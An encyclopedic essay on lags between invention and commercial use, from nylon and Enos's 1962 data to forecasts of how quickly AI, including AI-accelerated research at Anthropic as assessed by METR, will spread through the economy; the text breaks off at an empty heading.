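# Lags Between Invention and Commercial Use, and Whether They Apply to AI

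## What a lag between invention and commercial use is

The lag between invention and commercial use is the number of years between the first conception or working demonstration of a new product, process or method and its first sale or business use. Economists and historians have measured this lag for inventions as different as the zipper, radar and nylon, and many of the averages they report exceed ten years. Some people infer from those averages that artificial intelligence (AI) will also need decades to change the economy. Others answer that the delays came from building factories, running clinical trials and waiting for missing parts, and that none of these delays apply to a computer program.

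### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Economists divide the early life of a technology into stages. The *invention* is its first conception or working demonstration. The *innovation* is its first commercial use or sale, a narrower meaning than the everyday one, which covers almost any new idea. *Diffusion* is its spread from the first users to most of those who could use it. According to *Invention, Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation* (Godin, 2013), economists began to set out sequences of this kind in the late 1940s and early 1950s, and scholars have criticized them much less than the better-known "linear model", in which basic research leads to applied research and then to development.

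Nylon is a good example because historians know its dates almost to the day. In *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, the economist Enos (1962) calculated lags for nylon and 34 other products and processes. He dated an invention by "the earliest conception of the product in substantially its commercial form" and an innovation by the first commercial application or sale. He dated nylon's invention by the chemist Wallace Carothers to 1928 and its innovation by the chemical company DuPont to 1939, a lag of 11 years.

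The two dates simplify nylon's history. According to the American Chemical Society's *Wallace Carothers and the Development of Nylon*, Carothers arrived at DuPont in February 1928 to study how small molecules join into long chains, with no product in mind. In April 1930 his associate Julian Hill drew the first synthetic fibers from hot polyester, but they melted in boiling water, and by 1933 the work on fibers had stopped. It resumed in 1934, and on February 28, 1935 the group made the polymer that became nylon. DuPont chose it for full-scale production that July. Four years of engineering followed, because one of the two ingredients was still made only in laboratories, nobody had ever spun a textile fiber from molten polymer, and the company had to design a plant for a new process.

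So a strict reader of Enos's definition could start the count in 1935, since Carothers had no nylon in 1928, and get a lag of four years. Starting from Hill's fibers gives nine years. The end date is slightly uncertain too, because the bristles of Dr. West's toothbrushes contained small amounts of nylon by 1938. The same problem arises with the Burton process, an early way of making gasoline from heavy oil. Enos names two inventions for it, one from 1889 and one from about 1910, so the lag before the first commercial run in 1913 was either 24 years or about three. He called his choice of starting points in oil refining "quite arbitrary".

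### Two clocks

Nylon's 11-year lag ends with its first sale. The diffusion lag starts there and is the number of years between first commercial use and some stated level of wide use. Nylon's progress in this second period was much faster, at least at first. DuPont put 4,000 pairs of nylon stockings on public sale in Wilmington, Delaware, on October 24, 1939, and they sold out in three hours, according to *Synthetic Threads*, an article in the magazine *Distillations*. Nationwide sales began in May 1940, and by 1941 nylon had more than 30 percent of the hosiery market. From February 1942, all of DuPont's nylon went to military uses such as parachutes because of the war. Civilian production resumed after 1945, and by 1949 nylon and other synthetics dominated hosiery and silk had fallen out of favor.

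A diffusion lag can be measured only for a specified market and level of use. Nylon's lag was about two years if wide use means 30 percent of hosiery, and about ten if it means that synthetics had displaced silk, though the war accounts for more than three of those ten years. The lag was longer still for clothing in general, since synthetic fabrics spread into shirts, suits and dresses through the 1950s.

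The time a technology takes to reach the market can differ from the time it then takes to spread. Nylon was slow to reach the shops but sold widely soon after, and another technology could do the reverse. Quoting a figure for one interval as though it described the other, or adding the two together without saying so, causes confusion. *Big tech transitions are slow* (Roots of Progress, 2024), for example, gives a span of "decades or centuries" from the first practical invention to the point where the new technology has made older ones fully obsolete. Enos timed a much shorter process, so his 11 years for nylon cannot confirm or refute that claim.

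### Why the mean and the median differ

To generalize about lags, researchers collect many of them and report a typical figure, commonly the mean or the median. The mean is the sum of the lags divided by the number of lags. The median is the middle lag when they are sorted by length.

Among the products in Enos's table, Freon refrigerants took one year to get from invention to first sale, the insecticide DDT took three, the ball-point pen took six, nylon took 11, and the fluorescent lamp took 79 (a French physicist had the idea in 1859, and General Electric and Westinghouse brought out the lamp in 1938). The mean of these five lags is 20 years and the median is six. Four of the five products took less time than the mean, and the lamp alone accounts for the gap between the mean and the median. If the lamp had taken 30 years, the mean would drop to about ten and the median would still be six.

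These five exaggerate the effect, but it persists across all 35 products, where the mean is 13.6 years and the median, counting down the table, is eight. The mean is higher because a lag cannot be less than zero but has no upper limit, so the extreme cases are all long lags. Enos reasoned that if an innovation consisted of many independent steps, each taking a random amount of time, the totals would follow a normal distribution, which is a symmetrical bell curve, and the mean and median would be equal. Real lags do not fit this curve, since a normal distribution with the mean and spread of his 35 cases would have about one product in five going on sale before it was invented.

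Which figure to use depends on the question. A company that pays for a laboratory through every year of waiting should use the mean, because the longest lags cost it the most. The median shows how long a typical invention waits. Estimating the odds that a particular invention will take more than ten years requires the whole list, to count how many earlier inventions took that long.

### Forecasting from a reference class

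Counting earlier cases in this way is an established forecasting method. A *reference class* is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to a new case to base a forecast on. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky explained the reasoning behind this method in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977). A publisher who wants to predict a new novel's sales knows something about the book, such as its author and plot, and something about how similar novels have sold. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely mainly on the first kind of knowledge, even when they have little of it, and give too little weight to the second. That is one reason plans overrun. Planners leave out each possible mishap because it is unlikely, although the chance that at least one will happen may be large.

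In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) describes three steps for forecasting from past cases, a method he applied to the costs of railways, roads and bridges. The forecaster chooses a class of past cases broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison, works out how the outcomes in that class were distributed, and places the new case in that distribution.

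He retells a story of Kahneman's to show the difference it makes. Kahneman was on a team writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools, and its members privately estimated that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken. He recalled that about 40 percent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. One anecdote proves little, especially from someone who helped invent the theory, but Flyvbjerg also cites experiments in which people forecast more accurately after being asked simple questions about comparable cases.

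An invention that never reaches a buyer has no lag, just as the 40 percent who gave up have no completion time. Enos's table therefore describes only inventions that succeeded, and a forecaster who uses it has to estimate separately the chance that a new one will fail.

The average of the class need not be the last word. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that the forecaster start from an intuitive guess and pull it toward the class average, and that the strength of the pull depend on how reliable such guesses usually are. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type sell 4,000 on average. Suppose also that the editor, shown two manuscripts, could pick the better seller 80 percent of the time. Coin-tossing would manage 50 percent, so they rescale the 80 percent to run from zero (pure chance) to one (perfect foresight), which gives 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected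 forecast is

4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

An editor with no skill should say 4,000. They suggested the procedure and noted that nobody had yet tested it systematically.

Choosing the class is the hard part. A book belongs with others by the same author, with others on the same topic, and with hardcover novels in general, and these groups may have sold very differently. A narrow class usually gives better comparisons than a wide one, but fewer of them. Kahneman and Tversky gave the time a novel product will take to reach the market as an example of a forecast for which a class is hard to find, because the past cases differ too much from one another. Flyvbjerg concedes much the same about new and unfamiliar technologies, and his own data come from types of structures that people have built many times. He also grants that a forecast from precedent may miss unprecedented outcomes.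 Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), an economics blog post, quotes Kahneman's later advice to try more than one class. The forecast is probably about right if the classes all give similar answers, and needs more thought if they disagree.

### The argument about AI

The inference from old lags to AI goes like this:

1. Past technologies took a decade or more to get from invention to commercial use or from there to wide use.
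2. AI is a technology.
3. So people should expect a decade or more between AI's key ideas and its large effects.

This is a reference class forecast in which the class is "technologies" and the forecaster makes no adjustment for anything known about AI in particular. Step 1 holds for many averages, but the mean can exceed ten years even when most lags are shorter, as with Enos's products. Nobody disputes step 2 as stated, but people disagree about whether AI resembles earlier technologies in whatever made them slow.

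Step 3 covers both the lag from invention to first product and the lag from first product to wide use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Narayanan classes large language models (the programs behind chatbots) as an invention and an AI code editor as an innovation. Such products are already on sale, and the economist Robin Hanson notes in Overcoming Bias' *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* that millions of people pay roughly $10 a month to use language models. ("GPT" in his title is an economists' abbreviation for "general purpose technology", such as steam power or electricity.) For these products the first lag is over and only their spread is in doubt, but for AI methods that nobody has invented yet, neither lag has begun. The decade in step 3 also runs from the key ideas, several of which are already some years old, so a person could accept every step and still expect to wait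 less than a decade from now.

"Large effects" needs a stated threshold, as nylon's wide use did. Hanson means effects big enough to notice in statistics on economic growth or the share of people in work. Others mean the effects of *transformative AI*, which is AI whose economic effects would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Someone could consistently expect Hanson's kind within a few years and the transformative kind only after several decades, so two people who seem to disagree about lags may only be using different thresholds.

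Opinion on the argument divides roughly three ways. Hanson and others accept it, and expect AI to take decades to have its big economic impact because steam, electricity and personal computers did. Others think software-based AI escapes most of the old delays because it reaches users as a program over existing computers and networks. Hanson quotes Andrew McAfee's claim that it can "diffuse quickly via the internet", but disputes it. Still others think lags vary so much between technologies that the average cannot be used to predict the timing of any single one, including AI.

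## The view that AI will take decades, as earlier technologies did

The most detailed case for a wait of decades is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. They call electricity and the internet normal technologies too, and they expect AI's large effects to come the same way, through products, changed habits and reorganized firms, over decades. They describe this as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

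They divide the process into invention, innovation and diffusion, much as economists do, and note that diffusion may require new laws and new ways of running a firm. They argue that something limits the speed of each stage.

### What slows each stage

The number of AI papers doubles in under two years, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that new ideas arrive any faster. AI researchers crowd around popular ideas. For decades most of them neglected neural networks, the technique behind today's systems, though slow hardware also held neural networks back for years. One design, the transformer, has now dominated for most of a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analyzed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas break through less easily in fields that publish more papers.

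The step from method to product is easy for some tasks. A language model makes a translation app almost trivial to build, and the game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Chess suits this approach because a computer can simulate it perfectly and a lost game does no harm. A program that books travel or answers customers cannot learn by trial and error as quickly, because its mistakes cost somebody money. Much of what a firm knows is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the learning in each industry or even each firm. Privacy rules also limit how much data firms can pool.

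One of their examples at this stage has become less convincing. They pointed out that social media recommendation systems run on machine learning but still need about a million lines of hand-written code around it. By mid-2026, Narayanan was saying that AI already writes most code.

Their best evidence on diffusion comes from decisions with serious consequences. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what an individual will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child, and most of these still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Safety is a major reason, because it is hard to foresee how a complex model will fail. A tool for predicting sepsis from Epic, a health-records company, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics,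 which made cases easy to identify in testing but didn't help to spot new ones. The list covers only high-stakes decisions about individuals, though, so it is weak evidence about diffusion in marketing or programming.

In less dangerous work, AI can spread only as fast as people and organizations change their routines, as factory owners eventually did for electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) summarize this as "deployment is not diffusion" in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. A company can give a new feature to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models were released, fewer than 1 percent of its users were using them on a given day.

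### Why the slowest stage sets the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI brings benefits and harms when people use it, so the speed of research matters much less than the speed of use. Suppose, for example, that a method takes two years to discover, a product takes three to build, and firms take 20 to reorganize around it, for a total of 25 years. Instantaneous research would reduce the total to 23 years, while halving the time firms take to reorganize would reduce it to 15.

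In practice the stages overlap, because products improve through use. The main example is self-driving cars. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which led to better software. AlphaZero improved through a similar loop in hours, but the cars needed more than two decades, because safety limited how much developers could expand driving from one round to the next. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan wrote that AI in general has finished learning from the internet and now "needs to learn by doing".

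Because of this loop, faster research shortens the lag even less. If a product needs ten rounds of improvement, each with six months of laboratory work and 18 months on the road, it takes 20 years. Removing all the laboratory work would save five years.

A critic can dispute the number of rounds or the length of each. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary by Steve Newman, gives the reply that believers in faster progress would make. They would argue that some valuable skills, such as writing code, can develop in a laboratory, and that an AI that becomes extremely good at them might gain general abilities that let it learn other work with little practice in the field. The length of a round also depends a lot on the task. A bad lane change can kill someone, whereas a person can throw away a bad draft of a report and ask for another within a minute. Self-driving is therefore good evidence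 that such loops exist, but not that they take decades in office work.

Newman also observes that the forecast depends partly on what governments and firms choose to do. Narayanan and Kapoor think that societies should not let AI developers rapidly scale up experiments on people, and that regulators should slow the riskiest uses. If governments and firms ignored this advice, one of the limits on how fast AI spreads would be weaker. Newman raises the possibility that nimble startups, lightly regulated countries or companies that disregard rules, as Uber did with taxi laws, would adopt AI early and outcompete everyone else.

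### The test case of software engineering

Narayanan and Kapoor's main update in 2026 concerns programmers. They chose this occupation in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026) because AI is furthest along in programming, programmers have adopted it exceptionally fast, and few regulations restrict its use. If capability alone could transform a job quickly, it should have transformed this one.

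They describe knowledge work as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to make, making it, and delivering it, which includes checking the result and answering for it. AI compresses the middle layer. They cite a 2019 paper which reported that developers spend between 9 and 61 percent of their time coding, depending on the study. If AI reduced the time for a share *s* of the work to nothing and the rest stayed the same, each engineer's output would rise by a factor of

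1 / (1 − *s*).

That gives a factor of 1.1 for a share of 9 percent and 2.6 for 61 percent. Narayanan roughly estimates a third for each layer, which gives 1.5. He adds that the outer layers have grown to fill the time saved, so the real gain would be smaller.

The employment figures fit this account. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that the number of software engineers in the United States was still growing, though they estimate that growth was about 3 percentage points a year slower than it would have been without AI. The study leaves out the self-employed, so it may overstate the slowdown. But if a gap of that size lasted ten years, there would be about a quarter fewer of these jobs than otherwise. Employment is also an indirect measure of economic effect, since a country could keep all its programmers and get far more software from them.

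Software engineering also complicates the 2025 argument, which relied on people being slow to take up new tools. Programmers took up AI tools quickly, and Narayanan and Kapoor say the effect is now limited by the part of the job that the tools do not do.

In the interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk agreed with Narayanan that the change would take longer than Silicon Valley expects. But he asked what would stop AI from learning to choose problems and test results within three, five or ten years. He also suggested that new companies could organize themselves around AI from the start, so the change would not have to wait for old ones to reform.

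This reflects a general objection to all analogies with earlier machines. An electric motor replaced one part of a factory and left the owner to rearrange the rest. An AI system that could do a whole job, including taking instructions, asking questions and checking its own work, might fit into a company much as a new employee does. Second Thoughts similarly argues that people had to restructure jobs around earlier technologies, but AI might adapt itself to the job.

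Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better models will not remove the outer layers, because customers and employers need a person who understands the work and is accountable for it. This is a good reason to expect some people to remain, but a weaker reason to expect a delay of decades, since one accountable person might supervise a great deal of AI work. The objection has a weakness too, because it applies only to a system that does the whole job. If a system does 90 percent of it, colleagues still have to handle the rest, and somebody has to redesign the work around that gap.

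### Brooks's four time scales

The roboticist Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, expects long delays in research as well as in use. He thinks a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years, and sometimes much longer, to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. His example is the neural network. McCulloch and Pitts published the first computational model of a neuron in 1943, a version recognizable in today's networks appeared in 1960, deep networks overtook older methods of labeling images in 2012, and large language models came about a decade later. He counts this as 60 years of research. Hype, the second of his four time scales, moves much faster than the other three, and he thinks people make bad predictions by confusing it with them.

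Mass adoption comes next, and Brooks says that software "typically takes 20 years or more to scale up" even though an extra copy costs nothing to make. He attributes this to some businesses waiting to see how a program works for others and some not wanting to change how they operate. Bell Labs began developing the operating system Unix in 1969, and commercial versions were shipping 15 years later, but Microsoft Windows dominated the market. Linux, a free system modeled on Unix, appeared in 1991. Every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years, yet Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. Most backend systems and billions of phones now run on it.

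One example cannot show what software "typically" does, and this one is probably slower than most. Microsoft sold the rival product, so it had more reason than anyone to hold out. An operating system is also hard to replace because other programs depend on it, whereas a company can start using a chatbot without removing anything. Programmers took up AI tools quickly, which is evidence against a 20-year minimum, at least for early adoption. Brooks's reasons are more persuasive than his 20-year figure, because both reasons apply to any program that requires a business to change its habits.

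Brooks expects hardware to take even longer, and he also uses self-driving cars as an example here. He saw a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987 and rode in a forerunner of Waymo's robotaxis in 2012. Waymo now has permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny fraction of the cars there. If Brooks is right to class self-driving cars as hardware, they are a doubtful model for AI that runs on computers people already own.

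His last and longest time scale is for reshaping the world economy. He says this took more than 50 years of continuous large-scale deployment for each technology that did it, including domestic electrification, commercial aviation and container shipping. He gives no start and end dates for these, so the 50-year figure is a judgment rather than a measurement.

### Crawford on slow transitions

Jason Crawford's essay for Roots of Progress adds a reason for slow adoption besides reluctant users. A new technology usually starts out good at only a few things, and it can even increase demand for the one it will eventually replace. Railroads carried goods over long distances but did not reach farms and houses, so they needed horses at each end. The 1860 US agricultural census noted an "extraordinary increase in the number of horses". Crawford compares present AI to early steam engines, which could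 not produce rotary motion well. People used them for the jobs they could do while the engines improved. He guesses that the transition to AI will take decades.

A reader of the essay objected that news of an invention now spreads around the world in hours, which it could not do when the steam engine appeared in 1712, and that AI may itself speed up invention. Crawford agreed that both factors were real and could make this transition faster, but he still expected it to take decades. He did not explain why these factors would not shorten it further.

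Another reader asked him what would count as the end of the transition. If it ends only when the old technology disappears, the end comes very late. Railroads had already changed long-distance transport while the number of horses was still rising, and AI could likewise have large economic effects long before it displaces everything it eventually will.

### Slow invention and slow use

People may expect AI to take decades because they think inventions come slowly or because they think people are slow to use them, and different evidence bears on each belief. Brooks holds both beliefs. The AI researcher Lambert, in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), expects models to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train other models. He expects this to make experiments much easier, but not to make the models "dramatically different in nature".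 Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that invention has limits too, but they base their forecast on slow use.

A surprising laboratory result would therefore count against Brooks's figures for research but barely against Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast. They say that neither a disappointing new model nor a sudden breakthrough should change how many people accept their view. Testing it requires watching what happens after an AI system becomes able to do some economically important task. If the system's use and effects then spread within a few years, their forecast is wrong.

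The hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, treats it as central to his disagreement with them. In their 2025 guide, they replied that an AI cannot remove outside obstacles, such as regulation, by improving its own design. They conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that their framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, and named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He maintained that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. They do not think the discontinuity has arrived, and their August 2026 essay on two case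 studies is titled *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

The concession means that the speed of adoption depends partly on the speed of invention. Much better AI would not repeal laws or make hospitals trust it, but it might need fewer rounds of practice in the field, and it might take over some of the deciding and checking that programmers are still employed to do. Both changes would shorten the stage that the forecast of decades depends on.

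## The view that software-based AI escapes the long lags

People who expect AI to spread quickly can accept the historical accounts of nylon and the electric motor. They argue that each delay had a particular cause, and that a technology without that cause should avoid the delay. Kahneman and Tversky recommended adjusting a forecast from the average of a class toward what the forecaster knows about the case, but the adjustment here is very large. The argument for it relies on four features of software-based AI, each of which would shorten a different stage.

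### Copies cost almost nothing

DuPont took four years to go from choosing nylon to selling it because the company had to work out how to make the fiber in quantity. With software, this scale-up from working prototype to commercial volume nearly disappears, because each additional copy of a program costs almost nothing to make.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel extends this from programs to workers. Second Thoughts quotes his suggestion that Google could someday make a million copies of AI equivalents of its star engineers, including their judgment and unwritten know-how. Today, a firm has to find or train each good engineer it adds. Copying would also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that developers may have to relearn unwritten knowledge in each industry or firm. An AI that learned a trade in one firm could then be used in all the others, at least where the first firm did not guard that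 knowledge as a trade secret.

Running the copies costs money, however. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an experiment in which AI agents worked on a research problem for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power. That is roughly $22 an hour, which is cheap for a researcher, but the agents still need chips and electricity. Anthropic allows that spreading AI through the economy may take more of both than now exist, in which case part of the scale-up stage would return as the building of data centers and power plants.

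Copying software also doesn't reveal its faults. Waymo's robotaxis once began honking at one another in the middle of the night after crowding into a parking lot reserved for idling. The company can send a fix to every car at once, but it would have had trouble discovering the problem without gathering many cars in a real parking lot.

### The networks already exist

The second reason is Andrew McAfee's claim that AI can spread quickly over the internet. Factories needed a power supply before they could use electric motors, but most chatbot customers already have the computers, phones, internet connections and payment systems they need. This would remove the wait for supporting technology, and with it the early part of the diffusion lag, when many people who want a new product cannot yet get it.

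If access were the main obstacle, though, use should be fairly even among well-connected places. In its Economic Index report, which covers more than 150 countries, Anthropic found that Singapore's use of Claude was 4.6 times what its working-age population would predict and Nigeria's was 0.2 times, a 23-fold difference per working-age person. Use rose with income, as it did with earlier technologies. These figures cover only one company's chatbot. Poorer countries also have fewer computers, so low use there could reflect a lack of access or a lack of interest. The American figures are more useful because access varies much less between states. Washington, DC's use was 3.82 times what its population would predict, and Anthropic attributes the differences between states partly to their local economies, which suggests that people with access also need work that the tool is good for.

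Existing networks can also run short of capacity. Programmers recorded about one billion code changes in 2025 on GitHub, which stores much of the world's software. By mid-2026 they and their AI tools were recording 275 million a week, a pace of 14 billion a year, and GitHub was rushing to add capacity.

### Most software needs no permit

A drug company must complete trials before it can sell anything, whereas a software company can release a program on the day it works. That would remove the testing and approval stage from the lag between invention and first sale. Newman's example of Uber, which grew by disregarding taxi laws, suggests that existing rules may not hold a determined company back for long. The US government has so far added little regulation. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that the Trump administration has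 encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety.

This reason holds for a writing assistant but is weak for anything whose use is regulated, since an AI-designed drug still needs clinical trials. Anthropic, which expects fast progress, concedes that greater intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". Even work that needs no permit can be held up by work that people have to do. In the first weeks of a security project, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, and repairing them became the hard part.

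The freedom to release software also depends on policy, which can change. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia did not. Such a slowdown would create a delay that earlier software did not have.

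### AI may speed up its own research

The first three reasons apply to any software, but the fourth is specific to AI. If AI systems can do AI research, each improvement helps produce the next. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that this could make their forecast wrong.

The scenario *AI 2027* describes one way this could work. In Second Thoughts' summary, large numbers of AI researchers, better than any human, watch experiments as they run and stop the unpromising ones early, which frees computing power for the rest. Because the work happens in relative isolation inside a laboratory, it is not delayed by the slow rounds of practical use that held up self-driving cars.

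Anthropic presents evidence that a milder version has begun. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code, not their quality.

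Anthropic's controlled tests are more informative. The company gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks the model to speed up the program without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns against expecting similar speedups in real training, because their size depends on how inefficient the original program was.

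The 800-hour experiment tested something closer to research. The agents had to find out whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored them on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97 percent. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

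Claude models are still weak at choosing what to do next in research. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unproductive turn and asked the models what they would have done instead. A separate Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. It preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time on another 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well. Anthropic argues that great ideas arrive years apart and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which it says Claude does well.

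In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The R&D Automation Index uses a scale from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without any human. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning that it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Claude led 26 percent of this work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, and reached AL5 in none of it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that the company calculated the shares from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky. The index also doesn't measure speed, and a laboratory could hand a quarter of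 its tasks to AI without finishing any sooner.

### How much faster the research goes

An increase in one kind of work raises the overall pace only as far as the rest of the process allows. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. The formula for programmers in the previous section was a special case, in which AI reduced the time for part of the job to nothing. If AI instead makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster, the whole goes faster by a factor of

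1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

At Anthropic, human review became the bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes a later company study, which found that agents spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person to answer or approve something. Even if agents worked instantly, sessions would be only a fifth shorter, a speedup of 1.25. Employees get around this partly by running many agents at once, and by August each person's interactive agents were working six times as many hours as the person was.

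So the overall pace of research has to be measured directly. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called a higher figure plausible.

The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were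 as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many standard tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when every developer's models are included. METR suggests this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. If the earlier scores were too low, the company's acceleration is partly an artifact of a low starting point.

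METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. On that guess, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. That is less than a doubling, so Anthropic's August sentence may have been literally true. KSL reports that METR nevertheless judged that the public report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

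The 80 percent figure is the least certain of these numbers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures across the field, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A new kind of model can speed up progress whoever invents it. METR itself thought causes other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

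Employees give much higher figures. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had given some of its reasons in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report. Samples were small, and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. But the estimates of a 12-fold gain for employees and a twofold gain for the company could both be roughly right. By Amdahl's law, a company moves twice as fast if about 55 percent of the work that limits its pace goes 12 times faster and the rest stays the same.

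Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to know by how much. Georgetown University researchers had complained in CSET's *When AI Builds AI* that public knowledge of the subject depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. The METR report only partly changes that.

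People who believe in fast progress still took it as confirmation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a doubling put events several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, and noted that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and had little confidence in the conclusion. A loop that runs by itself would need more than a doubling, and METR found that people still direct the research and use AI mostly as an assistant.

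### From faster research to faster use

Doubling the pace of research brings better models sooner and shortens the invention-to-innovation lag for methods not yet discovered, but it does little directly to help firms use them. In the 25-year example in the previous section, even instantaneous research saved only two years.

The fourth reason therefore also requires AI to speed up its own installation. If AI can adapt itself to a job, as Newman suggests, an agent could in principle connect a firm's old databases, write the instructions for staff and correct its own mistakes as they appeared. There is some early evidence from Anthropic, where lawyers process more contracts than before, the accounts department handles more invoices, and managers now write code. But Anthropic is a young company whose product is AI, so it is about the most favorable case possible. Even there, the share of interactive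 AI sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent the next spring.

Anthropic expects that even if AI research becomes fully automated, bottlenecks outside the laboratory will still determine how fast most people's lives change.

The case for a short wait therefore depends on how long the skipped stages used to take. Nylon spent about seven years in research, from 1928 to 1935, and four in scale-up. Free copying would have saved the four years of scale-up, and doubling the speed of research would have saved another three and a half, cutting the lag from eleven years to three and a half. Neither would have done much for a technology that sat unsold for decades because customers saw no reason to change. Advocates of the fast view have good reasons to think that software-based AI skips the factory, the permit and much of the wait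 for supporting equipment, but they still have to show that these stages made earlier technologies slow.

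## The view that average lags say little about any one technology

Sceptics of the historical lags think a figure such as Enos's mean of 13.6 years combines so many judgments and such different cases that nobody can learn much from it about a single new technology, including AI. People who expect AI to spread slowly and people who expect it to spread quickly both treat the lags as settled facts and argue about their causes.

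### Dating xerography

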